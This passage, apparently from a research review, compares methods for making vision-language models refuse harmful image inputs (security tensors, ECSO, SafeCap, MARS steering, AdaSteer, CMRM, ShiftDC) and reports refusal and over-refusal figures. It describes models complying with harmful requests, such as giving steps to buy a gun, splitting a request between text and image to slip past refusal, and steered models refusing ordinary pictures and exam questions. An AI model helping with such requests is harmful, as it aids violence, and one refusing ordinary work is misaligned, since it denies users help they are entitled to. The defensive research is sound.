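TGA has to be applied during training. In *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried to get a similar effect in an already trained model without changing its weights. They trained a block of numbers, a "security tensor", and added the same block to every input.

Two kinds of trained tensor were tested, one textual and one visual. The textual tensor is a run of extra tokens placed between the image tokens and the user's text, 100 of them in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat and 300 in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. These tokens don't correspond to words. Each is a vector of the same length as the model's ordinary token vectors, and its values are adjusted during training. The visual tensor is added to the image's pixel values after the image has been resized. For LLaVA-1.5 it has 336 × 336 × 3 numbers, one for each colour value of each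 pixel, and their size is limited to keep them from obscuring the image.

The training data consist of 1,000 pairs of pictures and questions, in three sets:

- 400 harmful pictures, 100 each of blood, insulting gestures, guns and pornography, with innocent-looking questions and a refusal as the answer;
- 400 harmless pictures with questions worded like those in the harmful set;
- 200 ordinary pictures and questions.

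The training makes the refusal more likely on the harmful set. On the other two sets, it keeps the model's answers close to the original ones, using the same kind of divergence term as textual unlearning. The second set is meant to stop the tensor from reacting to the wording. A harmful example might pair a picture of an injury with the question "How can you make someone into this in reality?" Its harmless counterpart shows an aeroplane and asks how to train someone to pilot it "in reality".

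So this method does need harmful pictures, and it needs refusals to go with them. Its claim to transfer safety from text rests on how well it works for kinds of harm that were not in the training data. The test pictures came from VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench, and Li and colleagues split them into four types of harm the tensor had seen and four groups it hadn't (political, privacy, racial and other). These are simple averages of the refusal rates over each group of four, in per cent:

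| Model | Untreated, seen types | Untreated, new types | Textual tensor, seen types | Textual tensor, new types | Visual tensor, seen types | Visual tensor, new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 20.5 | 29.2 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 86.5 | 81.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 19.4 | 18.4 | 65.4 | 65.2 | 64.1 | 65.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 55.4 | 46.2 | 48.8 | 47.7 |

In most cases the tensors worked about as well on new types of harm as on those in training, which suggests they had not just memorised what guns and blood look like.

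The textual tensor had small side effects. It raised refusals of harmless requests from at most 0.5% to at most 1.75% and lowered the MM-Vet score by 0.6 to 1.6 points. The visual tensor had larger side effects. It raised refusals of harmless requests to between 5.75% and 7.75% and lowered the MM-Vet score by up to 3.9 points. Li and colleagues suggest that altering the pixels may disturb the picture's content. Both tensors did better than AdaShield, which adds a written safety prompt. On Llama-3.2, AdaShield raised refusals of harmful inputs to 75.55% but also made the model refuse 37.25% of harmless ones.

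### Did the tensors learn to recognise harm?

When Li and colleagues trained the tensors without the contrast set, which pairs harmless pictures with imitation questions, all three models refused at least 90% of that set because the tensors had learned to refuse a style of question. The models also refused 15% to 23% of ordinary requests, and they refused new types of harm less often. With the textual tensor on Llama-3.2, that refusal rate fell from about 81% to 51%.

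It may have introduced a different shortcut. Its harmless pictures come from CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels wide and look blurry when enlarged to the size a vision-language model uses. The harmful pictures come from other datasets. A tensor could therefore learn to separate the two sets by sharpness instead of harm, and make the model refuse a suspicious question whenever the picture is sharp. The test for false refusals wouldn't reveal this, since it uses ordinary questions. Li and colleagues could check by pairing sharp, harmless photographs with questions in the style of the harmful set.

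They do have evidence from inside the model that the tensors use the safety behavior the backbone learned from text. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, they compared the last token's hidden states within 100 pairs of harmless typed requests and 100 pairs of one harmless and one harmful request. The similarity scores for the two kinds of pair began to diverge around layer 9, and the gap was widest near layer 20. They call layers 9 to 20 the safety layers. When the harm was in a picture, they found no significant gap in these layers.

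Li and colleagues then compared each input's hidden state with and without the tensor. The tensors changed harmful inputs more than harmless ones, and this difference grew across roughly the same layers, 9 to 20. They take the overlap as strong evidence that the tensors activate the text safety mechanism for images.

A difference like this would be likely whatever the mechanism, because training requires the tensor to change the answers to harmful inputs and leave other answers unchanged. The hidden states for the two kinds of input must therefore diverge somewhere before the output.

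The difference in layers 9 to 20 fits Li and colleagues' account but doesn't establish that the tensor works through the same mechanism that drives refusal of text. A firmer test would disable that mechanism in those layers and see whether the tensor stopped working. Li and colleagues also point out that the tensors worked best on Llama-3.2, the model with the safest backbone, and worst on LLaVA-1.5. This adds only a little evidence, because there were three models and they ranked in the same order before any treatment.

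### Turning the picture into text first

If a backbone refuses harmful text but not harmful pictures, one can also replace the picture with text instead of changing the hidden states. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) introduced ECSO, a method of this kind that needs no training. The model first answers as usual, then judges whether its answer is unsafe. If so, it describes the picture in words, with the user's question in mind, and answers again using the description instead of the picture.

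The method relies on the ability of models of the time to recognise, in many cases, an unsafe answer after giving it. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, *Eyes Closed, Safety On* reports improvements of 37.6% on MM-SafetyBench pictures with the harmful phrase written in them and 71.3% on another test, VLSafe.

Other researchers also got good results from ECSO on older models. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it raised refusal of harmful inputs from 7.70% to 37.25% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 24.84% to 68.86% on Llama-3.2, though it also made them refuse 14.50% and 9.00% of harmless requests, respectively. ECSO scored 27.44% on Xu and colleagues' gun pictures, only about three points below TGA, which is good for a method with no training.

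D'Incà and colleagues retested ECSO in 2026 on the five newer models whose untreated refusal rates they had measured. The table shows how many percentage points ECSO added or took away:

| Model | Unsafe ViSU pictures, refused | HADES, neutral request, refused | HADES, neutral request, judged safe | MM-SafetyBench, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.5 | 0.0 | −2.2 | 0.0 |
| Molmo2 8B | +36.8 | +56.0 | +50.3 | +6.7 |
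| InternVL 3.5 8B | +4.9 | +0.1 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | +0.6 | +5.2 | +5.0 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.0 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.3 |

This training worked very well on Molmo2, except on MM-SafetyBench, but hardly helped the other four models. It did a little better on harmful videos, adding 3 to 9 points for InternVL, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5, and 18 for Molmo2.

D'Incà and colleagues trace the failures to the self-check, in which the model judges its answer without seeing the image and so can miss harm that only the image shows. They also suggest that models differ in how well they identify their own unsafe answers. ECSO seldom reached the step of describing the image, so it barely changed scores on general ability.

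Some of the ViSU results that showed little or no change may not be failures. The task is to caption a picture, and a model is arguably right to accept its own plain description of an unpleasant scene. This explanation fits the HADES results less well, because the requests there are for instructions. With ECSO in place, Llama Guard still classified nearly 65% of Gemma 3's answers as unsafe. However, Llama Guard was given the original harmful request, while Gemma 3 judged its answers from only the neutral request and the answers themselves.

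When ECSO does trigger, the second answer can use only what the description contains. If the description leaves out a small label or the position of someone's hands, the backbone can't take that detail into account, either to refuse or to help. The user also has to wait for a judgement, a description and a second answer.

### Does describing the picture make the answer safer?

In *SafeCap*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used a description but trained the model to write it. The model describes the picture and then answers in the same reply. It can still see the picture as it answers, so it can use details that a poor description leaves out. They trained four small versions of Qwen3.5. Two had already been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and the two marked "Base" had not.

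The effect of describing the picture was measured before any training. Each model answered the questions directly, then with an instruction to describe the picture first. In a third setup, a separate text-only model, Qwen3-4B, answered from the description alone. The scores below are averages over five safety tests, and higher is safer. The last column gives the results after SafeCap training, when the model describes the picture first.

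| Model | Untrained, direct answer | Untrained, description first | Untrained, text-only model answers from description | SafeCap, description first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 51.22 | 41.99 | 38.74 | 45.98 |
| Qwen3.5-2B-Base | 35.04 | 41.72 | 38.84 | 45.40 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.00 | 50.43 | 39.37 | 57.06 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 38.31 | 40.43 | 42.80 | 59.39 |

For the two instruction-tuned models, writing a description of the image first made the answers less safe, by 9 and 7 points. Giving the description to a text-only model made them even less safe. If the only problem were that the harmful content was in an image instead of text, both changes should have helped. Ma and colleagues don't say why the description makes answers less safe. One possibility is that models usually refuse in the first few words of a reply, and here the reply starts with a description.

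In one of their examples, the user supplies a picture of a pistol and a screenshot of an online marketplace, and asks how to buy the pistol there. Before the training, the model described a semi-automatic pistol and a marketplace that seemed to sell illicit goods, but still gave eleven steps for buying the gun. After the training, it described the same things but refused, and told the user to go through legal channels.

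The text-only results need some caution because they depend on how safe Qwen3-4B is. When Ma and colleagues gave the same descriptions from one trained model to the larger Qwen3-14B, the safety score rose by 4.72 points but was still far below the score for the vision-language model's own answers.

### How SafeCap trains the descriptions

In SafeCap, Ma and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight replies to each input and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A reply must first follow the required format, one complete description followed by an answer. It then earns two further rewards.

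For the answer, a judge model gives a usefulness score $u$ from 0 to 5 and a risk score $h$ from 0 to 5. The reward is

$$R_{\text{answer}} = u \times 0.35^{h}$$

A fully useful answer earns 5 if it carries no risk, but 5 × 0.1225, or about 0.6, if its risk score is 2. The judge's instructions give a usefulness of 0 to a refusal that doesn't engage with the question, so a bare refusal earns 0. A refusal that explains the danger and suggests something legal might score 3 for usefulness and 0 for risk, and earn 3. The scoring therefore encourages polite, helpful refusals and gives the model little incentive to refuse everything.

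The description's reward depends on how a text-only model, Qwen3-4B, answers the user's question from the description alone. A judge compares this answer with the vision-language model's own. If they agree on whether the situation is safe, the reward is a score from 0 to 5 for how much visual detail the description contains; otherwise it is zero. For example, a vague description of the pistol and the marketplace might lead the text-only model to give shopping advice while the vision-language model refuses. In that case, the reward would be zero.

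### What the training changed

Ma and colleagues report that SafeCap raised average safety by 3.7 to 19.0 points over the same models without SafeCap training, when those models described the image before answering. But the instruction-tuned models were less safe when they described the image first than when they answered directly. Compared with direct answers, the 4B model gained nothing (57.06 against 57.00), and the 2B model ended up about 5 points lower. For these two models, SafeCap mostly recovered the safety lost by describing the image.

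The results were different for the Base models. After SafeCap training, Qwen3.5-4B-Base's score rose to 59.39, from 38.31 when answering directly. Its average on six tests of visual ability, measured with the description first, barely changed, from 53.13 to 53.05. Ordinary supervised tuning on the same data reached 43.19, and preference tuning reached 41.36. Ma and colleagues matched the number of training steps, but each SafeCap step requires writing and judging eight replies per input, so the methods did not use equal amounts of computation.

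The gain for 4B-Base was very uneven. Its FigStep score rose from 35.80 to 84.00, but its score on MSSBench, which includes both safe and risky cases, fell from 52.91 to 49.29. A model that answered every question regardless of the picture would score about 50 on MSSBench if the two kinds of case were equally common. The training evidently helped the model refuse harmful instructions written in a picture, but did not help it notice when an innocent question becomes dangerous because of where someone is standing.

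Better descriptions don't seem to explain most of the improvement either. The text-only model's safety score was 42.80 when it answered from descriptions 4B-Base wrote before training, and 39.62 when it answered from those written after. In separate runs, Ma and colleagues removed one reward at a time. Removing the description reward lowered the safety score by 2.53 points, and removing the answer reward lowered it by 6.49. SafeCap mostly taught the model how to answer, which also helped when it answered directly. After training, 4B-Base scored 50.77 even when it gave no description.

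A safety score can also fall as a model improves, because a model that doesn't understand a harmful request can't carry it out. With the description first, the 2B-Base model's FigStep score fell from 50.20 before training to 39.60 after SafeCap. Ma and colleagues found that in 66 of the 81 replies that went from safe to harmful, the untrained model had only described an empty list, neither attempting nor declining the harmful request.

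SafeCap doesn't appear to make the models refuse ordinary pictures. On two tests of visual ability, refusal rates were 0.9% and 0.3%, though such tests are a weak check on over-refusal.

The reward for descriptions doesn't depend on whether they are true. The judge never sees the picture, and Ma and colleagues instructed it to score only the amount of detail. A description that called a toy gun real could lead both models to refuse, and so earn the full reward. Ma and colleagues read samples of the replies during training and saw no systematic invention. They left out a visual judge because they thought its mistakes would make the reward unreliable.

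## Can a refusal direction found in text be used on images?

A refusal direction computed from text alone can make vision-language models refuse far more harmful images. When D'Incà and colleagues steered Qwen3-VL 8B with one, it refused to caption 78.5% of unsafe pictures, up from 14.2%, and only 2.2% of safe ones. Their method needs no harmful images and no training, but it depends on correcting for something that all images have in common. It also lowered the accuracy of one of their five models on exam questions by about a quarter.

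Two papers gave reason to expect some transfer. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) showed that vectors computed from text alone, using only the language backbone, change how the full model responds to images. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) tested three models that produce both text and pictures. For every concept except spatial ones, there was a range of layers where vectors from text had more than 80% as much effect on the generated pictures as vectors from pictures. But refusing a picture that a user sends is a different task from generating one.

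### Steering with the raw direction

D'Incà and colleagues computed each model's refusal direction from 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary ones. They then steered the hidden state $h$ at one layer along that direction, $\hat d$:

$$\bar h = h + \alpha \langle h, \hat d \rangle \hat d$$

The term in angle brackets is the hidden state's score along the refusal direction, and $\alpha$ sets how much the formula amplifies it. With $\alpha = 1$, the score doubles. Doubling a negative score pushes the model further towards answering.

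A refusal direction computed without any images was tested on Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B, one layer at a time, while the models captioned safe and unsafe pictures from ViSU. For most layers, the models refused more of the unsafe pictures than of the safe ones. This is the basic evidence that the direction transfers from text to images.

The steered models also refused many safe pictures, and Gemma 3 refused nearly all of them when steered at layer 10. Increasing the steering strength didn't help. Qwen3-VL and InternVL refused more unsafe pictures but also more safe ones. Gemma 3 was less prone to false refusals, but its safety was already getting worse at $\alpha = 2$.

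### What all images have in common

D'Incà and colleagues traced the false refusals to the position of images in the model's hidden states. Both safe and unsafe images scored high along the refusal direction. Adding any image seems to shift the last token's hidden state a long way, and part of that shift happens to be towards refusal.

Pictures score high along the refusal direction just for being pictures, but the untreated models refused at most 22.9% of even the unsafe ones. A high score therefore doesn't make a model refuse a picture the way it does with text. Steering changes this because it pushes the model toward refusal in proportion to the score, so even a picture of a landscape gets a strong push.

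They correct for this by estimating the shared part and subtracting it, which they call centring. They average the model's hidden states over images filled with random colours, then subtract this average from the hidden state of every input. Random colours are a sensible choice because ordinary photographs would add their own content to the average, and subtracting an average that included harmful photographs might remove the signal that steering needs. Eight coloured images worked nearly as well as 128.

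Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier invented model, and the coloured images have an average hidden state of (9, 3). A safe picture has the hidden state (8, 2) and an unsafe one has (10, 5). Their scores are 6.4 and 10, so steering with $\alpha = 1$ pushes both strongly towards refusal. Subtracting the average moves the safe picture to (−1, −1), with a score of −1.4, and the unsafe one to (1, 2), with a score of 2.2. Because the safe picture's score is now negative, steering can leave it unchanged.

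D'Incà and colleagues measure the benefit of centring as the average cosine between unsafe pictures and the refusal direction, minus the average for safe pictures. In the example, this difference rises from 0.12 to 1.97, and it rose in the real models too. But this measure overstates the effect of centring, because subtracting the same vector from both pictures leaves the gap between their scores at 3.6. A threshold of 7.8, the score of the average coloured image, would have separated the raw pictures equally well. Centring is still useful because it supplies that threshold without anyone having to collect and label harmful images.

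### How MARS works

The full method is called Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering, or MARS. After centring, it applies a one-sided gate:

$$s = \max(0, \langle h_c, \hat d \rangle)\, \hat d$$

Here $h_c$ is the centred hidden state. If its score is negative, $s$ is zero and the model runs as usual. If the score is positive, MARS pushes the hidden state towards refusal.

The length of the push comes from the text prompts. MARS measures the distance from $h_c$ to the average of the answered prompts and to the average of the refused ones, and takes the smaller distance, $r$:

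$$\bar h = h + \frac{r}{\|s\|}\, s$$

(A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Dividing $s$ by its own length cancels out the score. Every input that passes the gate therefore moves a distance of $r$, whether it passed easily or barely.

In the example, suppose the refused prompts average (4, 6) in the centred space and the answered ones average (−5, −6). The unsafe picture at (1, 2) is 5 away from the refused average and 10 away from the answered one. It moves by the smaller distance, 5, and lands on the refused average. A borderline picture at (0.1, 0), with a score of 0.06, is 7.2 away from its nearest average, so it moves further than the clearly unsafe picture. An almost identical picture at (−0.1, 0) does not move.

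D'Incà and colleagues call the sphere of radius $r$ around the hidden state a trust region, and argue that a step inside it stays in the region the text data cover. That doesn't follow in general, because the distance to the text averages counts differences in every dimension, while the step goes in only one direction. An image that lies far from both averages for reasons unrelated to refusal would get a large step, and could end up well past any refused prompt.

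MARS adds the push at every position in the input but only at the first token of the output. The idea is that the first token largely determines whether the rest is a refusal.

### Choosing a layer from text

MARS steers a single layer, which it chooses without any harmful images. D'Incà and colleagues take a second set of harmful and ordinary prompts and give each layer three scores:

- how closely the refusal direction from the second set matches the original one;
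- how often a prompt from the second set lies nearer to the correct average, refused or answered;
- how far the ordinary prompts lie on the answering side of the midpoint.

They rescale the scores to a common range, add them up and pick the layer with the highest total. The chosen layers were 26 in Gemma 3, 25 in InternVL, 23 in Qwen3-VL, and 22 in both Molmo2 and Qwen3.5.

All three scores measure how the prompts are arranged in a layer, not the effect of steering there. A layer can clearly separate safe from unsafe inputs even if steering it has little effect. In *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026) found this in the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B. Safe and unsafe pictures were clearly separated at layer 20, but steering layers 18 to 20 left refusal of unsafe pictures between 80% and 84%, compared with 84% before steering. Steering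 layers 7 to 10 produced refusal rates from 6% to 96%. MARS steers the language backbone, so this result may not apply to it.

Selecting one layer with these scores worked reasonably well. When D'Incà and colleagues steered every layer instead, Gemma 3 and Molmo2 refused less than 1% of unsafe pictures, and InternVL's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a hard set of exam questions with images, fell from 36.5% to 18.0%. Leaving out the second score made InternVL refuse 32.8% of safe pictures. For the two Qwen models, leaving out any one score did not change the selected layer.

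### How much did refusal improve?

The table shows the results in per cent. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the untreated model and the second is for the model with MARS.

| Model | Unsafe ViSU pictures, refused | Safe ViSU pictures, refused | MM-SafetyBench, refused | HADES, neutral request, refused | Harmful videos, refused | MMMU, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 23.7 → 32.5 | 17.9 → 59.2 | – | 39.8 → 39.8 |
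| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 39.8 → 81.3 | 17.2 → 95.8 | 28.8 → 69.2 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 26.3 → 55.9 | 16.7 → 88.3 | 4.7 → 11.9 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 46.3 → 85.3 | 62.0 → 98.3 | 28.8 → 88.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 45.2 → 76.9 | 65.3 → 99.5 | 26.2 → 78.2 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

(For Molmo2, the paper also gives 92.0% on HADES and 67.8% on videos.)

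Refusal rates rose for every model on every test of harmful inputs, often by a lot. However, all these rates come from phrase matching, which may count some harmful answers as refusals. With MARS, 88.3% of InternVL's answers on HADES contained a refusal phrase, but Llama Guard judged only 79.8% of them safe. So at least 8.5% of the answers matched a refusal phrase and were still judged harmful. Llama Guard may have made mistakes, or the model may have apologized and then helped anyway. The latter would not be surprising, since MARS steers only the first token of the answer.

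MARS changed how Molmo2 responded to harmful videos, although neither the refusal direction nor the layer choice was based on videos. The test pairs harmful videos with requests that sound harmless. In one example, a cat is in a pool and the user asks how to replicate the actions shown. Without MARS, Molmo2 explained how to fill a basin and keep the cat in place. With MARS, it declined and said that the cat was being forcibly held in the water. In another, a hunter shoots a bird and the user asks how to do the same. With MARS, Molmo2 refused outright, though the hunting may have been legal.

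The test contains no safe videos, so we can't tell how much of Qwen3-VL's 88.2% comes from recognizing harm and how much from reluctance to discuss videos. Transfer to video also varied widely between models. D'Incà and colleagues note that InternVL's refusal rate rose by a factor of 2.5, in line with the other models, but it still failed to refuse 88% of the harmful videos.

### Centring and its limits

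Centring made the biggest difference to false refusals. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe pictures and InternVL refused 63.9%. Centring also made the two Qwen models refuse fewer unsafe pictures. Qwen3-VL's refusals fell from 97.9% to 78.5% on unsafe pictures and from 14.8% to 2.2% on safe ones, as one would expect from a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold doesn't explain the results for Gemma 3, where centring raised refusals of unsafe pictures from 26.4% to 43.3% and lowered refusals of safe ones. In that model, centring must have changed something else, perhaps the length of the push.

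The one-sided gate had less effect than its role in the method suggests. Removing it barely changed refusal rates and lowered MMMU-Pro scores by 0.5 to 2.2 points.

Even with centring, InternVL refused about one safe picture in ten, which would be hard to accept in a product. The worst side effect didn't show up in the captioning test. Qwen3.5 had the lowest rate of false refusals on ViSU, 0.6%, but its accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU and from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro. If refusals were equally likely on questions it would have got right and wrong, the model must have refused about a quarter of MMMU, which is more than the "modest over-refusal" D'Incà and colleagues describe. This suggests that diagrams and exam questions can pass the gate even when everyday photographs don't.

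MARS also raised refusal in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which had refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text prompts, so its refusal direction came from just those 33. Refusal rose from near zero by 32.1 points on HADES and 28.1 points on ViSU, and the model still accepted safe pictures. These gains are surprisingly large given so few refusals to start from, but about two thirds of the harmful inputs still got through.

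### A text method used on images unchanged

MARS includes a correction for images. AdaSteer, which Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, designed for text-only models, doesn't, so its results show how far steering gets without one. It uses two directions:

$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_r + \lambda_c v_c$$

The vector $v_r$ pushes towards refusal, and comes from the difference between harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered. The vector $v_c$ pushes back towards answering, to keep the model from refusing harmless prompts. The strength of $v_r$, $\lambda_r$, increases the further a prompt lies on the answering side of the refusal direction. The strength of $v_c$, $\lambda_c$, increases the more harmless the prompt looks. Zhao and colleagues fitted both relationships on text. AdaSteer raised the average defence success rate of Llama-3.1 on seven kinds of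 text jailbreak from 38% to 92%, and the model also answered slightly more of the harmless prompts that sound alarming.

D'Incà and colleagues applied it to their five vision-language models. The table gives the change from the untreated model in percentage points:

| Model | Unsafe ViSU pictures, refused | MM-SafetyBench, refused | HADES, neutral request, refused | Harmful videos, refused | MMMU, correct |
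|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.5 | −2.4 | −6.5 | – | 0.0 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.0 | +5.4 | +12.5 | +10.8 | +0.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | +2.4 | +6.0 | −3.3 | +1.9 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | +4.4 | +13.6 | +15.8 | +20.9 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +1.0 | +34.8 | +27.1 | +41.6 | +1.2 |

AdaSteer hardly affected captioning in any model, and on Gemma 3 it reduced refusal in two of the three tests. One possible reason is that every picture scores high along the refusal direction, which is the problem that centring addresses. AdaSteer would then treat each picture as already close to refusal and steer it only slightly.

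On Qwen3.5, however, AdaSteer is arguably the better method. It refused 80.0% of MM-SafetyBench inputs, compared with 76.9% for MARS, though on HADES it refused 92.4% to MARS's 99.5%. It was about 10 points behind MARS on videos and far behind on ViSU, but it slightly raised the model's MMMU score, which MARS lowered by 12.6 points. Someone using Qwen3.5 to answer questions about diagrams would have good reason to prefer AdaSteer.

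(MARS also compares well with SASA, the probe-based defence that Wang and colleagues trained on labelled examples, which made Gemma 3 refuse 71.1% of safe pictures.)

### Is it the same direction for images?

Another way to test transfer is to compute a refusal direction from image inputs and compare it with the one from text. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes text, images, audio and video, using the same harmful and harmless requests in each form. The cosine similarity with the text direction was 0.941 for images, 0.974 for audio and 0.896 for video.

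These images were the typed requests rendered as black text on a white background, so the result shows that the model processes text in a picture much as it processes typed text. When the researchers instead generated pictures of the content, the hidden states were much less similar to those for text, with a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to 0.7.

The direction changed more when a request was split between text and image, for example by typing "How can I make the thing in the image?" and putting the word "bomb" in the picture. The cosine fell to between 0.73 and 0.86, and the difference between the harmful and harmless averages shrank to between 45% and 72% of its length for text. Harmful and harmless inputs were therefore still separated along roughly the same line but lay closer together. The model refused about 75% of the split requests, compared with over 90% when the whole request came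 in one form.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, found a similar pattern with a direction taken from text. Harmful inputs that the model refused and those it answered still lay broadly on different sides, whatever their medium. But the more an image or other medium shifted the hidden states away from those for text, the more the two groups overlapped and the more often attacks succeeded. This matters for MARS because no threshold can separate inputs that overlap.

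### Directions that need images

Researchers can also compute the direction from image inputs. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) compared questions about pictures that a model had refused with ones it had answered. Every example includes a picture, so whatever all pictures share should largely cancel out when one group is subtracted from the other. Their questions were harmless but impossible to answer from the image. Steering changed refusal less than further training did, but it worked across different prompts and didn't make the models refuse answerable questions indiscriminately. This is evidence that the approach can be selective, but the study doesn't show whether it works for harmful requests.

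In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed images for a different reason. They wanted to let users choose what a model refuses, which they call configurable refusal. For example, a school might want a model to refuse everything except biology questions. A general refusal direction doesn't help decide which subjects are allowed.

Yang and colleagues get their direction by appending "Sorry," to questions that the model should refuse and subtracting the hidden states for the same questions without it. They then train a small network to adjust the hidden states when a question is out of scope and leave them alone otherwise. They argue that this kind of steering can drown out the picture, so that vision "contributes only weakly" to refusal. They therefore add a training term based on pictures without any text. It rewards the network for moving hidden states in the direction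 that leads from in-scope pictures to out-of-scope pictures with the refusal appended.

With 200 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope training examples, the four models refused 79.5% to 99.5% of out-of-scope questions and at most 10.5% of in-scope ones, according to human raters. Telling the models in a prompt what to refuse had almost no effect on one of the two datasets. When Yang and colleagues removed the picture-based term and gave LLaVA-1.5 a picture with no text, its tendency to refuse fell.

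This finding is compatible with the MARS results. In a science quiz, the wording of a question usually reveals its subject, so training on such questions does little to make a network rely on the image. In ViSU, the typed request is the same for safe and unsafe images, so a model that refuses only the unsafe ones must be using the image.

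## Does removing the shift that an image causes restore refusal?

Removing the shift restores much of the refusal that older models such as LLaVA-1.5 lose when a picture accompanies a harmful typed request. In one study, it cut the share of these requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered unsafely from 61.53% to 3.15%. Newer models lose much less refusal when a picture is added, so there is less to restore. Researchers disagree about which direction to remove, and a comparison across five models found no single best choice.

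MARS subtracts what images have in common to measure an input more accurately, then pushes the hidden state towards refusal. Other methods try to restore refusal with the subtraction itself.

### The image shift

The backbone learned to refuse from text. If a picture moves a prompt's hidden state out of the region where text prompts lie, the backbone may answer a request that it would refuse as text. This movement is the image shift. At a given layer, it is

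$$\Delta h(x) = h(x, \text{image}) - h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the last token's hidden state when the model reads prompt $x$ alone, and $h(x, \text{image})$ is its hidden state when a picture comes with the prompt. The repair subtracts an estimate $v$ of the shift, with $\alpha$ setting the strength:

$$h' = h(x, \text{image}) - \alpha v$$

In the invented two-number model from earlier, the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the model refuses anything that scores above 5.3. Suppose a harmful typed request has the hidden state (4, 6), which scores 7.2, and adding a picture moves it to (6, 1), which scores 4.4, so the model answers. The shift is (2, −5), and subtracting all of it restores (4, 6), which the model refuses.

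However, removing the whole shift also discards everything the picture contributed to this hidden state, and it can't help when the harm is in the picture. "Explain how to do what the image shows" is harmless on its own, so the text-only state gives the model no reason to refuse. Each method therefore removes only part of the shift.

### Subtracting the effect of a blank picture

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, introduced CMRM, short for Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation. They estimate the shift with a blank picture, which should have the effect of a picture being present without any content. The corrected hidden state is

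$$h^* = h(x, \text{image}) + \alpha\,[h(x) - h(x, \text{blank})]$$

If a blank picture moves the request in the example from (4, 6) to (5, 2), its shift is (1, −4). Subtracting that shift from (6, 1), the state with the real picture, gives (5, 5), which scores 7 and triggers a refusal. The result still differs from the text-only state by (1, −1), which is what the real picture added beyond the blank one.

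CMRM comes in two versions. The sample version computes the blank-picture shift separately for each prompt, and the dataset version uses one vector per layer, the first principal component of the shifts across many prompts. Both change the last token at every layer. (A later formula in the paper subtracts the bracketed term where this one adds it, which would push the state further from text. The paper's plots show corrected states moving closer to text, so the later formula is probably a slip.)

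Liu and colleagues tested CMRM on VLSafe, which pairs 1,110 harmful typed requests with harmless pictures that the model doesn't need in order to answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.91% of the requests without a picture, 56.87% with a blank picture and 61.53% with the original picture. The dataset version of CMRM lowered the rate with the original picture to 5.41%, and the sample version lowered it to 3.15%. The sample version also lowered the rate from 31.80% to 0.79% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, and from 57.09% to 1.46% for ShareGPT4V, another model with a Vicuna backbone.

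These large effects show that CMRM can restore refusal when a picture has disrupted it. VLSafe contains no harmful pictures, so the results aren't evidence that CMRM extends text safety training to them.

Some of the "safe" answers may also be failures to answer at all. In one example, the user asks how to hurt other people with skis. With the sample version at $\alpha = 1$, the model replies "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean", and with the dataset version at $\alpha = 2$, it replies "I am not sure about something". Neither reply is harmful, but both suggest that the model has lost some of its general ability to respond, as well as its willingness to help with violence.

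In Liu and colleagues' own tests, CMRM appeared to reduce ordinary ability only slightly. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 68.03% to about 66%. But over half of those questions have no picture, so ScienceQA is a weak test of how CMRM affects the model's vision.

### Removing only the part that affects safety

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, remove a narrower part of the shift and use a different starting point. Their method, ShiftDC, first has the model write a caption for the picture. It then compares the prompt plus picture with the prompt plus caption:

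$$m = h(x, \text{image}) - h(x, \text{caption})$$

The caption deals with the problem of harm that appears only in the picture, since the text version now contains the harm too. ShiftDC next projects $m$ onto a safety direction $\hat s$, the average hidden state of safe text prompts minus that of unsafe ones, scaled to length 1. It removes only that projection:

$$h' = h(x, \text{image}) - \langle m, \hat s \rangle\, \hat s$$

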